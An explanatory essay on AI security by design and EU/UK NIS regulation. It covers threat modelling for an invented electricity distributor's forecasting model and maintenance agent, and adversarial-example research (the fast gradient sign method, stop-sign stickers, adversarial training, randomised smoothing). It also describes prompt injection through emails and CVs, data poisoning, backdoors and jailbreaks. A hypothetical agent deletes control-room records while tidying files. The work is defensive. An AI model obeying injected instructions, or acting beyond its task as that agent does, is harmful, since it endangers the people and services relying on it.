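# Security by design for AI systems, and whether the NIS rules should cover them

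## What security by design and the NIS rules are

Security by design means making protection against attack a requirement from the first design decision, with the maker of a product carrying most of the burden. The NIS rules are laws on the security of network and information systems: the European Union's NIS Directive of 2016, its successor NIS2 of 2022, and Britain's NIS Regulations of 2018. They place duties on organisations that provide services people depend on, such as power, water, healthcare and digital infrastructure, to keep those services running.

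Security by design and the NIS rules are both hard to apply to AI. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can target it through the training data or an ordinary-looking input without exploiting a flaw in the code. The companies that train the largest models are also hard to classify under the law, because they both make software and run services that other organisations use constantly.

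### The principles of 1975

The idea of security by design is older than the phrase. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces it to Multics, an early system that let many people share one computer. The paper recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew five design principles from his work on Multics in 1974 and, with Michael Schroeder, expanded them the next year into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The tutorial used "security" for the mechanisms that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it.

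The eight principles start from the fact that security is a negative requirement, meaning that a system must allow no forbidden action. An engineer can check that a permitted action works, but showing that no forbidden action is possible is far harder, and in 1975 nobody had a complete method for doing it in a large general-purpose system. Without such a method, the principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious.

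Least privilege, the best known of the eight principles, means that every program and every user should work with only the permissions the job needs. A mistake then does less damage, and an auditor checking how someone could misuse a permission has fewer programs to examine.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice, because a faulty rule that grants access tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a rule that blocks access tends to let someone in, possibly without anyone noticing. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which people inside may use only in an emergency and outsiders cannot use to get in.

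The remaining six are to keep the design small and simple, check every access, make the design safe even when outsiders know how it works, require two separate keys for sensitive actions, share little machinery between users, and make controls easy to use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered them all as warnings rather than absolute rules.

The principle of least privilege carries over to AI better than the principle of simplicity. Simplicity was meant to let reviewers inspect the protective code line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Least privilege still applies in full because it limits what a program can reach, whether or not anyone understands how the program works.

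### Moving the burden to the maker

For decades, software makers left much of the security risk to their customers. They fixed holes after customers had installed the software, and customers had to apply the patches at their own expense. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand argued that makers should carry more of that risk. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) defines a secure-by-design product as one whose construction "reasonably protects against malicious cyber actors" who want access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. A product is secure by default if it is safe out of the box at no extra charge. The agencies compared such protections to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

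SQL injection shows how security by design differs from patching. The attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the site's program pastes that text into a command of its own. The maker can repair each vulnerable form as someone finds it, or use parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command and so remove this kind of flaw wherever the program uses them. The agencies recommended parameterised queries and programming languages that rule out common memory errors. They also asked makers to write a threat model for each product, stating what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can see and change.

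They conceded that all this may raise development costs and that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. They based their case on the claim that a few root causes produce a large share of the flaws.

Later data support this. CISA reviewed the vulnerabilities of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and published the results in August 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that most compromises in the period came from opportunistic criminals who scanned the internet for known flaws in badly written software. In CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, 41.5% of entries belong to types that have appeared nearly every year since 2019 on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard that the research organisation MITRE set out in 2007.

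It is less clear whether persuasion can change this. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks software makers to show measurable progress within a year of signing, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that the agency's two leads on the subject helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign such pledges. Zorz nonetheless judged that too many vendors have moved too slowly. The 41.5% figure does not show whether persuasion works, because it does not separate signatories from other companies and the catalogue includes flaws in products that predate the campaign.

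*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, by the two former leads (Zabierek and Lord, 2026), blames the trouble on incentives. It argues that the market rewards speed over customer safety, and that makers should be responsible because they are best placed to prevent harm. If that is right about the market, companies that follow voluntary guidance act against their short-term commercial interest, which is a reason to consider legal duties.

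### How a model comes into being, and who does what

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as a collection of text and a neural network. The network is a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often billions of them. These numbers, called the model weights, are random at the start.

Training sets them. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The program then computes the loss, a measure of error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Finally the program shifts each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

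new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The program repeats the cycle over an enormous amount of text. A second round of training usually follows, on examples of good answers and people's ratings of the model's replies.

An AI model's behaviour is determined by its weights, which depend on the training data, rather than by rules a programmer wrote. Someone can therefore change the product by tampering with that data, or obtain the model by copying its weights.

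After testing, the developer either publishes the model's weights for anyone to download or keeps them on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. The choice matters for security because a developer can correct or withdraw a model it hosts for all its customers at once, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The model receives the user's request, usually along with standing instructions from the company that built the product and any documents the product has fetched. It then produces an answer piece by piece. Some products also connect the model to software tools so it can send email, run programs or change records. A model that takes such actions with little human direction is an AI agent.

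Several organisations may be involved in producing one AI system's answer. Suppose a software firm sells a hospital a service that summarises doctors' notes, and the service sends each note to a model that an AI laboratory trained and hosts. The laboratory is the AI developer because it trained the model, and it is also an AI provider because it offers the model to others. The software firm is a provider too, although it trained no model. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a patient's note leaks, the weakness could be at any of the three.

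Official guidance follows roughly the same lines. In November 2023 CISA (2023) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) released guidelines for developing AI systems securely. CISA says they are for providers of any system that uses AI, including systems built on other companies' tools, and lists separate guidance for organisations that deploy AI developed elsewhere.

The agencies consider nearly all of ordinary software security applicable to AI systems. When CISA (2023) and a larger group of partners updated the secure-by-design guidance that October, they addressed it to makers of AI systems and models as well. The Australian edition, ACSC's *Overview*, states that fundamental security practices still apply to these systems. Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, made the fullest argument in August 2023. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*,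 they wrote that AI is a type of software and that its engineers had neglected routine precautions. They wanted programs that open model files to guard against hidden code, and they wanted software makers to include models and their data in their lists of components. An attacker who wants a false output can craft a deceptive input, but can also use familiar methods to break into the server the system runs on. Attacks peculiar to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

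That advice is a sound starting point, but it is less convincing for a system that reads text from strangers and can act on it. An attacker can put instructions in that text without breaking into anything. A language model has no dependable equivalent of the parameterised query, because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

### What the NIS rules are for

The NIS rules focus on the service and the people who rely on it. In June 2024, a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, disrupted care. Ellison writes in *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement to strengthen regulation of critical sectors* that the attack showed how much health services depend on online technology. A failure in a supplier's systems would keep patients waiting even if the hospitals' own computers were working perfectly.

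The law addresses this kind of risk by placing duties on the organisations in the chain. In the 2016 Directive, the European Union set security and notification requirements for operators of essential services and digital service providers. The stated purpose in the preamble was to promote a culture of risk management and make sure that authorities hear about the most serious incidents. Security measures for digital services had to take into account incident handling, business continuity, and monitoring and testing, among other things, with the stated aim of keeping the service running. In the preamble, the European Union (2016) justified covering digital companies on the grounds that many businesses rely on them and "might not always have alternatives available".

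A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and Britain did so with the NIS Regulations 2018 while it was still a member. The Regulations stayed in force after Britain left the EU. In 2025 Ellison, the NCSC's director of national resilience, described them as the country's only cross-sector cyber legislation, and that November the government introduced a bill to widen them. In the EU, the first Directive ran into problems because each state decided largely for itself which organisations to cover and what to require of them. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) repealed it, dropped the distinction between essential operators and digital providers as obsolete, and set a common size threshold across a longer list of sectors. It divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities, with closer supervision for the essential ones. Member states had until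 October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law. The Commission proposed amendments in January 2026 to make compliance simpler, according to its *EU cybersecurity policies*.

### Three problems that share a name

"AI security" can mean protection against attacks on AI systems, attacks made with AI, or harm done by an AI agent that nobody attacked. People often confuse these problems, although they need different remedies.

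An attack on an AI system targets the model or its surroundings. The attacker may steal the weights, tamper with the training data, or use an adversarial input, which is deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong output. Lai and Spring described inputs that make cars misbehave on a road course or hide objects from security cameras. Whoever builds and runs the AI system is responsible for defending it.

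In an attack made with AI, the attacker uses the model as a tool, and the victim may own no AI. Zabierek and Lord pointed to recent advances in using AI to find defects and write programs that exploit them. They noted that most of the defects are of the same types that topped the lists twenty years ago. Much of the remedy is therefore better ordinary software. Guarding the model against intruders helps only where the attacker would have to steal it, and many attackers can open an account or download a public model instead. Limiting misuse is a separate task for the provider.

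An AI agent can cause harm without being attacked. For example, a water company might let an agent tidy its file storage, and the agent might delete records that the control room needs. The definition that CISA and its partners adopted in 2023 covers malicious actors, so this case falls outside it. Least privilege would still have helped, and Saltzer and Schroeder justified that principle mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors. The absence of an attacker matters even less under the NIS rules, because the water supply is at risk either way.

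The damage alone may not show whether an AI system was attacked. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. If the water company's agent had deleted the records because of a sentence hidden in an email, the damage would look the same, but the event would be an attack on an AI system, which an investigator could establish only by finding the email.

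### Supplier or utility

A flaw in a software product is present in every copy the supplier delivers, so it makes sense for the supplier's legal duties to cover design and updates. A power company, by contrast, provides a continuous supply, and an interruption also stops its customers' work, so the law requires such companies to plan for disruption, report incidents and accept supervision.

Whether an AI company is more like a software supplier or a power company depends partly on how it provides its models. A company that publishes its model's weights looks much like a software supplier, since customers can keep running their copies even if it closes. A company that hosts a model for thousands of businesses is somewhat like a power company, because one failure can reach all of them within the same hour. Some of those businesses could switch to a rival model the same day, but others have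 built their work too closely around one model to do so. The EU's 2016 reasoning about users without alternatives would apply far more strongly to the businesses that can't switch.

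## How to map the threats to a machine-learning system

A company that depends on an AI system it cannot easily replace needs to know how the system could fail and which failures the company could prevent. The usual way to find out is to write a threat model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, requires developers and "system operators" (deployers and the firms that install or maintain AI for them) to analyse the threats to their systems.

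Mapping the threats takes four steps: listing the assets, finding where outsiders can supply input, working out what each attacker knows and can change, and tracing the harm that follows.

### An invented example: the electricity distributor

This example uses an invented electricity distributor that carries power from the national grid to 600,000 homes and businesses. The distributor uses two AI systems. The first, a forecasting model, predicts demand at each substation for every half-hour of the next day. The distributor trained this model on its own servers, using five years of smart-meter readings, weather records and holiday dates. Its planners rely on the forecasts to decide when they can safely take a line out of service.

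The second system is a maintenance agent bought from an AI provider, which trained and hosts the underlying language model. The agent reads fault reports, equipment manuals and emails from contractors. It can also search the equipment records, write work orders, book repair crews and order parts. It cannot operate switches, but crews follow its work orders when they disconnect equipment.

The distributor develops and deploys the forecasting model but only deploys the agent. It can therefore inspect everything about the forecasting model but very little of the system underlying the agent.

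### Assets and ways in

The asset list should cover much more than the model. *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a guide for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes data, the people involved, processes such as data collection and training, and developers' software tools. For the forecasting model, the distributor would list the meter readings, the weights, the servers and the daily forecast. For the agent, it would list the standing instructions (the prompt), the connected tools, the passwords for those tools, the records the agent can read, and the service as a whole. ETSI also wants the inventory to show how the assets depend on one another.

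Unused functions belong on the list too. A companion guide from ETSI (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that handles only text but runs on a model that also accepts images. Its owner should consider what someone could do by sending it an image.

The next step is to trace each asset back to the places where outsiders can affect it. The forecasting model takes readings from meters in customers' homes and weather data from another company. The agent takes in text from anyone who can email the maintenance desk or write a manual. Outsiders can also affect the agent through its provider, which can't control every point of entry because developers of large models collect training data from many websites that other people run.

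### Sorting attacks by stage, goal and knowledge

A list made this way soon becomes long and repetitive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a taxonomy for organising it. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

The first step in mapping threats is to separate attacks by stage. Attacks during training, such as data poisoning, change what the model learns. Attacks during use, such as adversarial inputs and prompt injections, work through the model's input without changing its weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It usually involves both stages, because the attacker plants it during training and supplies the trigger later, so a defender has two chances to stop it.

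An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an integrity attack), or extract information. NIST calls the last of these "privacy", although it covers secrets such as the model weights as well as personal data. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. The attacker is then often an ordinary user, and the victim may be someone else.

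Mapping the threats includes asking what the attacker controls. With a generative model, this may be some of the training data, the model itself, or documents and web pages that the model will read. Many attackers can only send requests to the model, which is called query access.

Attacks can also be classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and gray-box attacks lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test defences against the worst case.

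An attacker who starts with little knowledge of a model may steal it, or reconstruct it from its answers, then study the copy in private and use stronger methods. Some strings of text that defeat the safeguards of an openly published model also work on closed ones. The distributor should therefore not rely much on its provider's secrecy for protection.

The taxonomy doesn't cover ordinary intrusions, which it leaves to existing security catalogues, or failures that involve no attacker. An electricity company has to plan for both. Polemi and Praça include human error, fire and flood among the threats, along with deliberate attacks. This suits a company that must keep supplying power.

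### Harm and priorities

The risk from an attack can depend on how the system is used. The ETSI guide rates prompt injection through documents as high risk for a chatbot that helps with recruitment, but low risk for one that summarises internal papers.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, says the worst case for a system with tools is whatever would happen if the attacker could use those tools directly. To work this out, the ETSI guide suggests listing every connection and its permissions, then asking a security specialist what damage they could do with them. It also recommends checking what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order.

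An attacker who could write work orders through the distributor's agent could send a crew to disconnect the only line to a hospital, or tell a crew that a live cable was dead.

The distributor's threat table might look like this:

| Asset | Way in | What the attacker needs | Stage and goal | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model's training data | False readings from customers' meters | Control of many meters for months | Training; integrity | Forecasts for one district are too low, and equipment overloads |
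| Daily forecast | Altered weather or meter data | Control of a data feed, and ideally a copy of the model | Use; integrity | Planners take a line out of service on the wrong day |
| Weights and meter records | Stolen staff password | A login to the server | Either stage; privacy | Household data leaks, and the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the model |
| Forecasting service | Vulnerable software library | Knowledge of a published flaw | Use; availability | Planners have no forecast |
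| Agent's tools | Instructions hidden in an email or manual | An email address | Use; integrity | A false work order cuts off customers or injures a worker |
| Equipment records | Instructions hidden in an email or manual | An email address, and a way to receive what the agent sends out | Use; privacy | Network plans reach an outsider |
| Limits on the agent's answers | Carefully worded requests | A user's login | Use; misuse | The agent explains how to disable safety equipment |
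| Provider's language model | Poisoned data or a tampered component | Access to one of the provider's sources | Training; integrity | The agents of all the provider's customers share a hidden behaviour |
| Agent service | Attack on the provider's servers | Enough traffic to overload them, or a way in | Use; availability | Work orders stop, possibly at many companies at once |

The ETSI guide advises recording how likely each threat is and how severe its effects would be. By those measures, the distributor should deal first with instructions hidden in emails, because the attacker needs little and someone could die. The stolen password comes next, because it could lead to several of the other harms. An intruder on the forecasting server could copy the weights, change the training data and shut down the service. Poisoning through the meters is less urgent, since it takes months and planners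 might notice that the forecasts for one district kept being wrong.

### What changes from ordinary software

Some of these threats would look familiar in any computer system, but machine learning changes how far a company can understand and remove them.

One reason is that nobody can fully specify what a learned model should do. An engineer can write down the rule for calculating a bill and check the program against it. No such rule gives the correct forecast for every combination of weather, date and meter readings, so the distributor trained a model. A reviewer can measure how often the model has been wrong, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit model weights the way they can often audit open-source code.

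Mathematics cannot currently fill the gap either, because the widely used learning algorithms have no general proof of security. Developers adopt many defences simply because they seem to work. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. They still consider testing worthwhile because it makes that prompt harder for an attacker to find. A good test result should therefore lower the likelihood in the threat table, but it does not justify deleting the row.

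Language models pose a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data in one stream of text. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

Specialists disagree about how to describe prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix, whereas prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone less trusted can trick into using its permissions. The disagreement has little effect on the practical advice, since Vassilev and colleagues also suggest designing systems as if injection can succeed. But David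 C's description is safer for a threat table because it treats the risk as permanent.

Machine-learning systems are also harder to repair. A programmer can often correct one faulty line without changing the rest of a program, but a behaviour learned from bad data may be spread across many weights. The dependable way to remove the influence of that data is to retrain the model without it, from the beginning or from a copy saved before the data was added. Developers can instead adjust the existing weights, which takes less computation, but Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers have recovered information that such methods had supposedly removed. Researchers have also found backdoors that survived both customers' own additional training and training meant to make the model safe.

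The size of this problem depends on the model. The distributor could probably retrain its forecasting model quickly if it could tell the false readings from the true ones. Retraining the provider's language model would be a far larger job. Some flaws can be fixed without retraining. The provider may be able to block a harmful input, and the distributor can remove one of the agent's permissions the same day. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for when they cannot supply an update. It also advises them to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.

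As with ordinary software, one flaw may exist in every copy of a model and in every product built on it. An attack that works on one model also sometimes works on another that a different company trained, so switching providers may not remove the weakness. If several electricity distributors used the same AI maintenance agent, the same malicious text could work against all of them, and a regulator looking at each company separately might miss the shared risk.

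### What stays the same

Stolen passwords and vulnerable libraries still threaten machine-learning systems. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain, including its dependence on code written by others. Polemi and Praça therefore recommend securing the general computer systems first, then adding measures for AI, and finally measures for the particular sector. They illustrate the need for the last step with the energy industry and its smart meters.

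Some evidence supports this order. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 survey in which Grosse and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks respondents reported were on ordinary infrastructure. Only 2.1% (about three people) reported attacks with adversarial inputs, and 1.4% (about two) reported poisoning.

Those figures are weak evidence about today's risk. Respondents could report only the attacks they had noticed, and poisoning is hard to notice. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents. In December 2025 David C described reports of prompt injection as regular, and in May 2026 CISA (2026) noted that organisations were increasingly building agents into mission-critical environments. The survey is a reason for the distributor to fix passwords and libraries early, but not to postpone work on its agent.

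### Keeping the map current

A threat table goes out of date whenever the system changes. ETSI requires a new threat review each time someone adds or changes a setting, throughout the system's life. For instance, if the distributor let its agent approve payments for parts, a hidden instruction in an email could cost money as well as disrupt repairs. A change at the provider can matter just as much, and the distributor may not know about it unless the provider tells it.

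ETSI deals with this by requiring developers to tell deployers about threats they cannot resolve, so that deployers can include them in their own threat models. Deployers must then inform the system's users. If an outside company is responsible for a risk, the standard recommends that deployers get assurance that the company can handle it. The distributor can ask its provider for test results and a list of known weaknesses, but it cannot inspect the training data, so its assessment of the language model will depend largely on what the provider is willing to disclose.

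## Attacks on a model in use: adversarial inputs and prompt injection

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data or weights may still control its inputs. If the inputs are numbers, such as pixel values or meter readings, the attacker can alter them slightly to cause a wrong output. If they are text, the attacker can write instructions in them. Researchers understand the attack on numbers better because the basic weakness follows from arithmetic.

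### Why small changes add up

Adversarial inputs work even against one of the simplest kinds of model, a weighted sum. Suppose the electricity distributor had an alarm that warned planners when a district was likely to overload. The alarm multiplies each meter reading by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*·*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

It sounds whenever the score is above zero.

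Now suppose an attacker can change every reading by at most *e*. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers each reading that has a positive weight and raises each reading that has a negative one. All the changes then work in the same direction, and the score falls by

*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

With 10,000 readings, weights of size 0.01 and *e* = 0.02, the attack changes each reading by only 0.02 but lowers the score by 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2. A score of 1, which should set off the alarm, becomes −1, so the alarm doesn't sound.

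Random errors of the same size have much less effect because most of them cancel out. Each error moves the score up or down by 0.0002, but the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of readings, so it is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02. The deliberate attack moves the score a hundred times as far. An engineer who tested the alarm with random meter faults would find it very stable and miss the weakness.

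The attacker's advantage depends on controlling most of the inputs. An attacker who tampered with 100 of the 10,000 meters could move the score by only 0.02, while one who took over the feed carrying all the readings could move it by the full 2. Images are easy targets because whoever supplies an image file chooses every pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why neural networks misclassified images that looked the same to people as images the networks got right. They showed that a model based on a plain weighted sum has the same weakness, which some had suspected came from the networks' extreme non-linearity. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The rate rose to 99% when they shifted the pixels by up to a quarter of their range, although people could still read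 the altered digits.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that a neural network, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behaves much like one when its input changes only slightly. To attack it, they needed to know whether raising or lowering each input value would make the answer worse.

The calculation that trains a network can supply this. Training shifts the weights to lower the loss *L*. The attack holds the weights fixed, works out how the loss changes with each input, and shifts the inputs to raise it:

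altered *x* = *x* + *e* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

The sign is +1 or −1, so each input moves by the full *e* in whichever direction increases the error. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation per image.

Setting *e* to the smallest step in an ordinary image file changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave for one photograph. On handwritten digits, with *e* at a quarter of the pixel range, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence in these wrong answers was 97.6%, so rejecting uncertain answers would have caught few of them.

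The explanation is less well supported than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks made up of many pieces, each of which behaves exactly like a weighted sum. If the explanation were strictly right, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece, but they lay on different ones. The networks were also less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The arithmetic is therefore exact for a weighted sum but only a rough guide for a network. The attack can still succeed because the loss only has to rise overall, even if unevenly.

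### Stickers on a stop sign

These early attacks altered image files. In 2017 it was unclear whether they would work on a real object, which a camera sees from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign to try to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign.

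The researchers searched for a single pattern that would work across many photographs of the sign, and limited it to patches that resembled graffiti. In stationary tests from 15 positions, the classifier read the sign as a 45 mph limit every time. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The classifier read the sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of those frames. Without the stickers, it recognised the sign correctly in every frame checked. Against a second classifier, similar stickers worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames filmed from the car.

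The conditions favoured the attackers. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and knew all their weights, and they cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser cropping, the success rates fell to about 70% and 60%. A car must also find the sign in a wider scene, using a different program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reached the conclusion in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method fooled one detector.

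The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a whole car would behave, or about the vision systems of 2026. It did show that changes in distance and angle do not by themselves protect a system, and that an attacker may not need access to the victim's computers. The stickers escaped suspicion because people are used to graffiti, but they were plainly visible, so a defence that works only against invisible changes would not stop them.

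### Training on attacks

The most successful practical defence has been adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested an early version on handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or more, as expected, since random changes tend to cancel out.

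Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise goal. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

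Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and *S* is the set of changes δ the attacker may make, for example all changes of at most *e* per pixel. The attacker solves the part in brackets by finding the most damaging change, and the developer solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep the damage low.

The training program applies several small gradient-sign steps to an example, cutting the total change back to the permitted size after each one. It then updates the weights using the altered example and its correct label. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the program must carry out an attack before each update.

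If the model had almost no loss under the worst permitted change, no permitted attack could fool it, but it is hard to know whether the program has found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at similar losses every time. They took this as evidence that no attack using the same kind of gradient information would do much better, but it was not a proof.

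Their best model classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the figure was 46%.

*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that has evaluated more than 120 models with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In its main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, which reproduces some of the scores, lists three models that classify 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1% of pictures correctly under attack. Peng and colleagues built the top model in 2023 and trained it on an additional 50 million synthetic images. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a version of the leaderboard from early 2024, in which the same model classified 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly. The attacks therefore cause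 it to misclassify about 22 more pictures in every 100.

Even those scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. RobustBench mainly measures whether particular attacks fail, and researchers have broken many published defences by testing them more rigorously.

A company using adversarial training must also decide what to include in the set *S*. For its forecasting model, the distributor might include small errors in every weather reading and large errors in the readings from a few meters. The training would offer no assurance against an attack outside that set.

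### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee, although for a narrower set of attacks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates exactly how much protection it provides. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an input, labels each one with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

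Adding a small deliberate change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. If the noise is large compared with the change, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't move far. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case for any classifier and found that the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the winning label's share of the votes, and *p*B is the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to about 1.16.

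The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of length 1 could move one pixel value from 0 to 1, or move 1,000 of them by about 0.03 each.

The formula requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of photographs that the system labelled correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius. Ordinary accuracy is the share it labelled correctly without an attack.

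| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger certified radius requires stronger noise, which also hides what is in the picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (Goli and Farnia, 2024) gives this as a reason the radius can be small for large images. Cohen and colleagues were more hopeful about large images, because a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under more noise than a small one.

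The guarantee is also slow to compute. The system can only estimate the vote shares, so Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph to keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. That took 110 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.15 seconds for an answer without a certificate.

Stickers like those on the stop sign would probably make a change larger than any of these radii, because turning just 100 pixel values from black to white makes a change of length 10. The system also declines to answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker can force close votes with changes slightly shorter than the certified radius. Smoothing can thus protect against wrong answers but leave the service open to disruption, which matters to a company that needs an answer every half-hour.

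### Instructions hidden in text

Adversarial training and smoothing both start from a set of changes that should not affect the right answer. Such a set is hard to define for text. Adding the word "not" to a sentence may reverse its meaning, while adding a whole paragraph may change nothing important. An attacker who sends an email also writes all of it, so there is no limit on how much they can alter. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, still treats prompt injection as part of the older problem of adversarial inputs and calls it "a hard, open problem".

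In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the instruction into the system, for example to make a shop's chatbot reveal its standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in an email, web page or file that the system will read while working for someone else, as in the email attack on the distributor's maintenance agent.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates them by the attacker's aim. A jailbreak seeks a seriously unsafe answer, whereas an indirect injection can seek anything the user did not want, even a reply in another language. An injected instruction may therefore look harmless on its own, in which case a filter for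 dangerous content will miss it. For example, "Order twelve transformers" is a normal request from a planner but an attack if it comes from a stranger's email.

The NCSC argues against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because databases and language models work differently. Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection because a database handles values and commands differently. David C points out that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far.

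Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritize trusted instructions, or mark which parts of the text are data. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk, but describes them as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He is most doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises against using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

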